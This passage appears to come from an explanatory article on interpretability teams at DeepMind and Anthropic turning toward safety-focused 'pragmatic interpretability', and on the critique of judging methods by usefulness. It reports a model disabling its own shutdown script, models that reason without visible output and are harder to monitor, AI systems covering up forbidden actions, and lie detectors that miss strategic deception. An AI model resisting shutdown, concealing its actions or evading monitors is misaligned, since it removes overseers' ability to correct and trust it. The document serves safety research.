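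Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved their interpretability research towards safety problems of this kind. In December 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely and had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers pick a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a "proxy task" that measures progress on it with today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

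The team gave several reasons. AI was advancing quickly, and near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far away, while partial understanding had already proved useful. The forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". The team's own SAE research had also disappointed them. They had predicted that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. They now use SAEs mainly for discovery.

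The simplest method can be to read the model's written reasoning rather than look inside the model. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The researchers read its reasoning and traced the behavior to confusion over two conflicting instructions. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more of what it does, which makes monitoring its activations more urgent.

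Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey writes that they now favour research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Besides monitoring, Lindsey cites a growing need to investigate real incidents, including those in which AI systems launch cyberattacks on real people and systems or try to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led the model to act, and they seldom know in advance which variable will explain it.

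### Usefulness as a standard

Judging a method by its usefulness on a practical task helps because the result can show that the researcher's assumptions are wrong. Nanda's team learned more from the failed prediction about SAE probes than from months of improving reconstruction scores. But someone has to choose the task, and that choice reflects an assumption about which variables matter. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception.

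*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the new standard favours whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it improves understanding. It argues that language descriptions of activations fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the verbaliser may invent the reasoning it reports. The warning about invented reasoning is fair, but the faulty training data behind the Russian answers was a real discovery, which the team confirmed without the verbaliser.

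Nanda's team answer the general worry by arguing that a task can itself test understanding, for instance by requiring a prediction that could turn out false. They also disagree among themselves about how much research should start from curiosity alone. They report that Lindsey's team explore freely first and find objective tasks most useful as a check at the end. That order seems better suited to unnamed variables, because nobody can write a benchmark for a variable before thinking of it.

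When researchers judge methods by usefulness, their assumptions therefore enter through the choice of task instead of the choice of method. This is still better, because other researchers can see a stated task and propose a different one, while few would notice an assumption inside a sparsity penalty. Blind audits come closest to testing a search for unknown variables, because the auditors don't know which variable was planted, but the people who planted it still had to think of it first.
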